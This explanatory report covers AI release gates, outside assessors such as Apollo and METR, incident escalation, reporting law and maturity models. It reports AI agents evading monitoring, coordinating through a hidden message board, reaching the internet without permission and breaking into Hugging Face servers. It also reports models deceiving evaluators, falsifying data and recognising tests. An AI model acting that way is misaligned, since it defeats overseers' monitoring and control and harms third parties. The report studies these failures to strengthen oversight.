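David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He thought that fixing problems as they appear would fail once AI agents act on their own. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes the essay and includes OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

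Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several overlapping safeguards keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He thought the problem was the company's culture, and that new rules and laws would not be enough to fix it. His account matches what in-house ethics staff at other companies told interviewers about launch dates. It is stronger evidence because he worked on the documents that accompany a release, but he is one former employee describing one company.

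His criticism came five days after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The two are compatible because a company can withhold a model that does badly on its tests and still give its staff too little time to look for problems the tests don't cover.

OpenAI had also lost several people who would normally work on such decisions. By mid-August, its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people with safety backgrounds had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, nonetheless called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that AI companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios cautioned that nothing guarantees they will, partly because of market pressure.

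A company can also relieve the pressure by making its gate easier to pass. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The companies' replies are unconfirmed. Weaker commitments make later release decisions harder to judge. If a company lowers its standard and a product then passes, the gate will appear to have worked. But weaker commitments don't prove that a company has released a product it would previously have stopped, and a company might drop a promise because it turned out to be impractical.

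### The decisions that outsiders hear about

Journalists report cancelled launches because they are unusual, and companies sometimes announce them to look responsible. But few people outside a company learn that a reviewer asked for different training data or that a team turned a feature off by default.

Suppose reviewers at a company's release gate assess 200 products in a year. They cancel 2, restrict 18, alter 60 and approve the other 120 unchanged. The press reports both cancellations and one of the restrictions. Anyone relying on those reports would conclude that two-thirds of the gate's interventions are cancellations, when the true share is 2.5% (2 of 80). They would also miss the other 77 interventions.

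OpenAI has made at least one such change with little publicity. The newsletter writer thezvi writes that the company took a misbehaving internal model offline to build new safeguards. By thezvi's account, OpenAI shared the story but didn't post it on its official account because it worried that people would see it as hype. Customers could not have noticed the change themselves because the model was internal.

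Companies can also leave failures undisclosed. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it had historically treated misbehaviour by its models "largely as a research question" and discussed it mainly in research publications. Anyone judging OpenAI's release gates by its announcements alone would have learned about the Hugging Face incident in July but not about the wiki takeover.

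Companies could correct much of this without revealing secrets. Each year, they could publish how many products they cancelled, delayed, restricted, altered or approved unchanged. They could also publish how often executives overruled the reviewers and how many products launched before their review was complete.

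## Outside assessors at frontier AI developers

OpenAI relied heavily on its own tests when it decided to release one version of Astra and withhold another. Frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, also let a few outside organisations examine their models. METR, a research non-profit, studies what AI agents can do on their own and how they might cause harm. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or sabotage work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for several kinds of severe risk.

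Developers usually call these organisations third parties, but many work under contract and are therefore second-party auditors. They need the developer's permission to see a model before launch, and the developer can generally launch it regardless of what they find.

### What assessors can see

Outside assessors may get much more access to a model than customers, who can only send requests and read the replies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Some tested a version with fewer safeguards to find out what the model could do. Several could also read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This text may reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose when its answer does not.

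The time developers give outside assessors varies widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The exercise wasn't tied to a launch because METR was studying the risks from AI agents working inside these companies. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

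Even a government body depends on the companies' cooperation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. But Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. Later that month, Kelly (2026) described a second refusal by Anthropic in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, along with reports that OpenAI might withhold a model too.

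### What developers changed

In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and retrain. Its staff first retrained the models to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether a malicious user could make them highly capable at biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the resources to repeat such an experiment, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI changed the final retraining procedure on their advice. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

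That advice changed the test, not the product. It could still have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI might have relied on a weak test to clear models it couldn't take back once people had downloaded them.

A government assessment that summer did change a product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and kept testing it after the July launch. The center found two security flaws that could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said in September that it had fixed both within one business day of receiving the report. The fix is easy to attribute to the assessors, although customers had already been using the flawed version.

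It is harder to tell whether an outside assessment changed Anthropic's decisions about Claude Opus 4, which it launched in May 2025. Apollo Research lists its findings on models from several developers in *Scheming research*. It found that an early version of Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied by then, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its safety report when it launched a later version. The company explained that the early version followed harmful instructions too readily, a problem it had not yet dealt with when it gave Apollo the model.

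Anthropic therefore seems to have known what needed fixing and probably would have fixed it without Apollo's advice. It didn't ask Apollo to formally assess the finished model, so the evidence that the deception had declined came from Anthropic's own tests.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples it also remarked that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

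A simple calculation shows why awareness matters so much. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at some fixed rate when it doesn't. If it recognises half the tests, an observed rate of 0.17% implies a rate outside tests of:

0.17% ÷ 0.5 = 0.34%

That would still be low. But a model can recognise a test without remarking on it. If it recognises 99% of them, the implied rate is:

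0.17% ÷ 0.01 = 17%

OpenAI went ahead with the launch after an inconclusive result, which gives a developer nothing specific to fix. In February, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released it too. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at one point wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" when Apollo tested it in October.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before launch comes too late. Developers often use a model internally long before they sell it, and it could do serious harm during that time, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model and how staff respond to a warning, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo wanted developers to give outside evaluators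 the same access that employees have.

### Who controls the report

An assessor with deeper access sees more of what a company wants to keep secret. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required an assessor to get written approval before publishing. Anything the assessor learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential.

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both promising outside evaluators more freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026), the two companies were meanwhile seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

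The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A third person told Reuters that to judge a model's risk, outsiders may need information that the company considers a trade secret. For example, a training method might make a model more capable and also teach it to deceive.

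Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports both companies' responses to the Reuters account. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. By its account, evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but newcomers need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. The company said that it usually takes out confidential details, and that evaluators are free to tell readers about large cuts.

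In their answers, OpenAI and Anthropic both concede some control, but OpenAI's answer is looser than its 2025 contract excerpts. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is an example of such an arrangement. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and saw more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. The investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the omissions they had marked. Readers have to trust them on this, but the investigators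 could hardly have written the report without access to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company named the first four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16.

| Assessor | What it examines | Agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
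| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of an assessor's terms. The non-profit takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Its staff can read chains of thought, transcripts of earlier tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe, but Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will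 report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public has good reason to want those results.

The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. However, the terms Transluce has published don't require the committee to act on the findings, and Transluce can't stop a release itself.

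Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

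Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

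### Apollo's complaint

The first public dispute came less than three weeks later. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a much broader plan to examine training, testing and internal use, and to find out whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its safeguards.

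Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI had described the assessment as having two stages, so "initial" may mean that it planned to widen the access later, but four months is not long to wait for that.

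Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check. The talks were still going on in early December.

If the narrower scope stands and Apollo finds nothing wrong in that one part of training, OpenAI could truthfully cite an outside review even though nobody independent had examined how the model behaved in internal use. This is the risk of audit washing that Goodman and Trehu described, but the agreement allows Apollo to explain the limits of its work.

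### Access and independence

Critics argue that an assessor who needs a company's permission will be reluctant to upset it. An organisation that publishes a harsh report might not get access to the next model, and losing access may also mean losing staff and funding. Outsiders can't tell how often this softens findings. But the UK institute's experience shows that a developer can decline to take part, and Apollo's shows that a signed agreement may not determine what an assessor gets to see.

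Defenders of confidential work reply that it lets assessors find problems earlier and see more. *Gender Shades* needed only the access of an ordinary customer, but customers can't see what a model does during training or what it writes in a hidden chain of thought. Secrecy can also protect users for a while. If the American testers had published ChatGPT Agent's flaws before OpenAI fixed them, attackers could have exploited them.

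This reply justifies less control than the companies have. To fix a problem early, the developer needs to hear about it some time before the public does. OpenAI asks for such a period in its principles for assessors, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. But the developer doesn't need to choose the evaluators, limit their questions or decide which evidence to remove. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for redactions, though someone other than the developer could rule on disputed redactions.

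Being paid by the developer creates a similar dependence for assessors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, but said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. The success of the Gujarat reform, which paid auditors from a central fund, supports Anthropic's view.

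A law could at least stop developers from refusing outside assessment altogether. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to have independent evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months, though the developers would still hire the evaluators. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and other large technology companies disagree about the proposal.

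## Incident reports and escalation

Most outside assessors and many in-house reviewers can't stop a launch. But a company that disregards their findings may have to reconsider if the product harms people once it is in use, or if an employee takes the findings to someone more senior who disagrees with the decision.

Incident reports and escalation are both unreliable. An incident report depends on somebody recognising the harm and connecting it to the product, and an employee who goes over a manager's head takes a personal risk. A written escalation procedure is meant to make both routes depend less on luck and courage.

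### How an escalation procedure works

The invented company's hiring tool launched with an impact ratio of 0.82, which fell to 0.71 after an update. The company's incident procedure starts with a trigger, an event that opens a case even if no one thinks it matters. The trigger might be a monthly ratio below 0.80 or ten similar complaints. Automatic triggers catch only what the company has thought to measure, so any employee should also be able to open a case.

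Someone outside the product team then grades the case. The grade determines who decides, how soon, and what happens if they don't.

| Grade | Example | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A ratio between 0.80 and 0.85 | Product manager | 30 days | The case becomes serious |
| Serious | A ratio below 0.80 | Head of product | 5 working days | Engineers restore the last version that passed |
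| Severe | The tool rejects everyone from one group | Chief executive | 24 hours | Engineers switch the tool off |

The decision-maker should be a named person with a deputy, because a committee that meets monthly can't keep to a five-day deadline. She also needs the power to pause or withdraw the product. It helps if she has a less drastic option, such as going back to the version with a ratio of 0.82, because she is more likely to use it than to withdraw the tool entirely.

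Finally, she records her reason. Suppose she keeps the update because only 50 people applied that month, so the low ratio could be chance. If 1,000 people apply the next month and the ratio is 0.70, that reason no longer holds, and whoever raised the problem can use the record to show this instead of starting the argument again.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of a New York Times report on the earliest. Months before the break-in, two employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could launch on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security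 measures.

These employees reached people with authority, so the escalation itself worked. The executives simply decided that the launch date mattered more.

Later warnings reached staff but did not prevent a breakout. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test could continue. Twenty-two days later, on July 19, agents took control of a machine underneath their test environment and then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

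OpenAI later wrote that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The on-call decision may have looked reasonable to people who see many false alarms, especially if they didn't know what the other team had seen in May. A rule that raises the grade when two cases share a cause would have helped, as long as both teams recorded their cases in the same place.

OpenAI has since built new monitors. In a replay of the incident, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). This is encouraging, but the engineers who ran the replay knew what they were looking for. An earlier flag also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test after the alert in June.

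### A test of eight escalation criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether escalation rules catch the incidents they should. Its framework is for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, not whether a company should withdraw a product, but a company has to solve many of the same problems when it writes its triggers and grades.

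An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. **Cause:** did AI help to cause the incident?
2. **Scope:** do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, did someone steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern:** does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
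5. **Severity:** what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility:** could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that other systems might share?

The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents qualified for escalation and two for an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The other three were discarded under the framework.

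One of the discarded cases was an alleged failure to escalate. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company didn't alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case fell outside the framework because AI hadn't caused the attack. A company's own procedure would need to cover such cases, since the company had the warning.

The test is more useful for showing where the rules fail than for estimating a success rate. It produced five escalations out of ten, but the researchers designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

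### Harm spread across many users

The criteria worked well for a single serious event with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They worked less well for harm that builds up across many people. In one of the ten incidents, thousands of users who weren't coordinating with each other used the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, including children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour. A full day at that rate would produce:

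6,700 × 24 = 160,800 images

AI clearly caused the harm, and no exclusion applied. The incident did not meet the third criterion because it involved no weapons, stolen weights or loss of control. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity. At those scores, a rule that required reports only for incidents at level 4 or above would produce no reports for 160,800 images if an assessor graded each one separately.

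Under the fourth criterion, however, the assessor grades the images together because they had the same root cause. The researchers rated the combined harm at level 4 or 5. It had also spread across borders, so the case escalated.

That grade relied on judgement, though. When the researchers applied the scale's numerical definitions, the combined harm reached level 3 in several categories but no higher in any of them. The scale has no way to add a 3 for distress to a 3 for loss of dignity. A stricter assessor could have followed the same procedure and not escalated.

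The hiring tool would cause this kind of harm too. Each rejected applicant loses only one chance at a job, so the company might never receive a complaint that looks serious.

European financial regulation already requires firms to group computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no such provision in SB 53. The EU AI Act acknowledges that harm can spread at scale but provides no method for detecting it.

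Even combining incidents won't help when the harm has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for serious mental-health problems. If any such harm counted as an incident, the rule would be triggered every week and people would soon ignore it, but a rule that requires a distinct event might never be triggered.

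The researchers suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track their usual fraud losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose 0.07% of a company's 700 million weekly users normally show these signs, and the company sets its tolerance at 0.08%. Exceeding that tolerance would mean that over 70,000 more people than usual were showing these signs each week, and someone would have to explain why.

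One objection is that this treats the first 490,000 people as normal. A company that sets its own baseline also has a reason to set it high. An independent audit before launch could help by measuring the baseline while the company can still change the product cheaply. Later monitoring results could then be compared with that baseline, so the audit would remain useful after launch.

### What the law requires companies to report

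California's SB 53, the law behind the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, also requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The EU AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems, including most hiring tools, to report "serious incidents".

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
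|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, injury or property loss after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
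| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the widest infringements and infrastructure failures |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | The national regulator where the incident happened |
| What the company must do next | Nothing more under the reporting rule | Investigate and take corrective action |

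The last row matters most for product decisions. The European rule requires fixing the problem as well as reporting it, while a Californian developer can file its report and leave the model unchanged. It is unconfirmed whether the European duties for high-risk systems have begun or the proposed postponement has delayed them.

Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues contrast these laws with international health rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

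The break-in at Hugging Face showed how high California's reporting threshold is. OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but the state said the hack didn't meet the threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Legal commentators at LawAI concluded that three of the four categories didn't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. They thought the break-in might meet part of that definition but doubted it met all of it.

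European rules might not have helped either. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the research model that OpenAI mainly blamed was for internal use only, and *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rules may not cover it.

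OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It is unconfirmed whether the state has since amended it.

The European definition is broader for a hiring tool, because discrimination can breach fundamental rights. But the developer of a tool with a ratio of 0.70 would first have to decide whether that gap broke a particular law, and may never file a report if it doesn't reach a conclusion. Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody has turned such obligations into something a developer can look for in its own data.

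### Whether reports have changed products

No public evidence shows that a report filed under either law has led a company to change a product, but this may have happened, since the reports are largely confidential. California's emergency office must begin publishing annual summaries by January 1, 2027, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The summaries will be anonymised, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but won't be able to check what any developer did about them.

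Reports outside these laws have had clearer effects. OpenAI soon fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws that US government testers reported, and it withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. In both cases the company could act quickly on a specific fault. Neither case shows what happens when a report goes to an emergency office that can't order a fix.

Experts nevertheless think better reporting is worthwhile. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing information about incidents came second for importance, and written plans for responding to them came third for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. The rankings also reflect what experts expect to work rather than measured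 results.

A small addition to the law would produce better evidence. A developer could file a second report 90 days after the first, stating whether it had withdrawn, restricted or altered the product, or left it unchanged. The state could publish the totals without naming anyone.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees' fear of losing their jobs for raising concerns became part of a public dispute in October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

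OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further detail in that statement.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes, according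 to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three authors who support AI whistleblowers.

According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers may have been hiding something, or they may have used the setting for ordinary privacy, as many people do. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why that justified firing them, and requested answers by November 13. Whether OpenAI replied is unconfirmed.

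Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company needs to protect some information, even from people with good intentions, but how other employees interpret the dismissals also matters. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about them had already discouraged open disagreement over safety.

That effect could be large even if only a few people notice each problem. Suppose two employees see a fault, and each independently has a 70% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

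1 − 0.3² = 0.91

If fear halves each person's chance to 35%, it becomes:

1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58

The company would then hear nothing about roughly four faults in ten, compared with one in eleven before.

Under SB 53, frontier developers can't adopt policies that stop covered employees from disclosing a danger to public safety or a violation of the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the people who use it what the company is doing about their reports.

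But SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might not be covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law also protects disclosures only to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to outside groups such as METR. It may therefore not protect the conversations at the centre of the dispute, even if the researchers' account is correct.

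Companies that invite outside audits could reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance which employees may speak to the assessors and what those employees may share. An employee who followed those rules would have a clear defence, and the company could still punish someone who leaked a trade secret.

### Acting after the harm

Critics say incident-driven review comes too late, since someone has to be harmed before the company reconsiders. It also directs attention to whatever is in the news. A company may call an urgent meeting about a chatbot that insults a celebrity but none about a hiring tool that quietly rejects qualified applicants. Managers who want the headlines to stop may choose the fastest repair instead of the best one.

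The interviews with ethics staff complicate this argument, because a crisis often gave the staff unusual influence. Similarly, a warning about poor monitoring didn't slow OpenAI's tests before the break-in, but within weeks of the break-in the company had paused training and tightened its monitoring. Concern about Astra's hacking ability also played a part, but the original warning was about much the same weakness, and executives gave it far more weight once the harm had occurred.

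An audit that a company first ignores can become useful in a later crisis. A crisis rarely leaves time for careful study, so staff who already have a measurement and a tested repair are more likely to get the repair adopted. An ignored finding can also carry legal weight. California sued OpenAI in November over the hacking, and the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Written warnings from employees could support a claim like that, so company lawyers may discourage employees from writing them.

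Reporting near misses would let companies learn from a failure before it hurts anyone. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, so that pilots have less reason to hide them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require near-miss reports. A rule like aviation's could have covered the agents' forbidden internet use in late May, almost two months before the Hugging Face incident became public.

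## Surveys and maturity models

Most of the public evidence about incidents and escalation comes from a few very large AI developers. Surveys reach hundreds of companies, including banks and hospitals that rarely make the news, so they could show how often ethical reviews change products. But researchers have mostly asked executives which procedures their companies have. They often score the answers with a maturity model, a scale that ranks how developed an organisation's responsible-AI practices are.

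### How a maturity model works

Whoever designs a maturity model first chooses its dimensions, such as staff training or bias testing, and describes several levels for each. At the invented company with the hiring tool, bias testing might be at level 1 if nobody does it, level 3 if some teams do, and level 5 if every team does it before each launch and after each update.

The designer also has to decide what counts as evidence. An assessor could ask to see saved test results or accept a manager's word. Finally, the designer has to decide whether and how to combine the ratings. A company can make up for poor testing with excellent training if the ratings are averaged, but not if the lowest rating becomes the overall score. Some designers prefer not to combine the ratings.

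### Microsoft's model

One of the best-known models is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023), developed with the help of 90 specialists and practitioners. It has 24 dimensions, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading". Some dimensions concern organisation-wide matters, such as leadership and policies. Others concern how teams work together and how they measure, reduce and monitor risks.

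Several levels describe product decisions. On the dimension that covers a team's motives for building an AI product, a level 2 team that finds an ethical problem puts off the fix indefinitely or until a later release. At level 3 it delays the launch to fix at least the major problems, and at level 4 it may decide not to build the product. But on the leadership dimension, a refusal to release products with major known risks appears only at level 5, which the researchers call "highly aspirational". They evidently thought few companies had such a rule in 2023.

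Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against calculating an overall score, because the dimensions differ in importance and depend on one another. Excellent leadership, for example, achieves more than excellent tools. They also warn that the levels aren't equally spaced. A company has to meet all the criteria for one level before it can claim the next.

The model is meant for planning. On its web page for the *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (2023), Microsoft suggests a workshop in which people from different parts of a company pick a few dimensions, agree on a target level for each and list what they need to do. Participants do the rating themselves. The researchers recommend that senior leaders and product teams both rate the company, and treat any disagreement as a sign that something needs work.

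*Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), an Association for Computing Machinery conference paper, appears to report the same research. It also has 24 dimensions in the same three groups, and draws on interviews and design sessions with 90 experts. Its main findings are that the dimensions depend on one another, that collaboration is essential and that ethical work should start early in a product's development. These findings are experts' views of what maturity looks like. The researchers call their framework an initial step, and they did not test whether companies with higher ratings release different products.

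### A model based on the NIST framework

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed rules for evidence and scoring. It turns the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary AI risk framework into 60 statements grouped into nine topics. An evaluator can score every statement or only the topics, and leaves out any that don't yet apply to the system.

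For each one, the evaluator gives a rating of low (1 point), medium (2) or high (3) on three measures. Coverage is how much of the recommended work the company does. Robustness is whether it does the work regularly, across the company, and with enough money and trained staff. Input diversity is how wide a range of people it consults. The total determines the score:

| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
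|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose an evaluator scores the hiring-tool company on measuring risk. The company tests for nearly all the recommended risks (3 points), does so regularly but with too few staff (2 for robustness), and consults nobody outside the data science team (1 for input diversity). That makes 6 points, or a score of 3. A more generous evaluator might give it 3 for robustness and 2 for input diversity, which makes 8 points and a score of 4.

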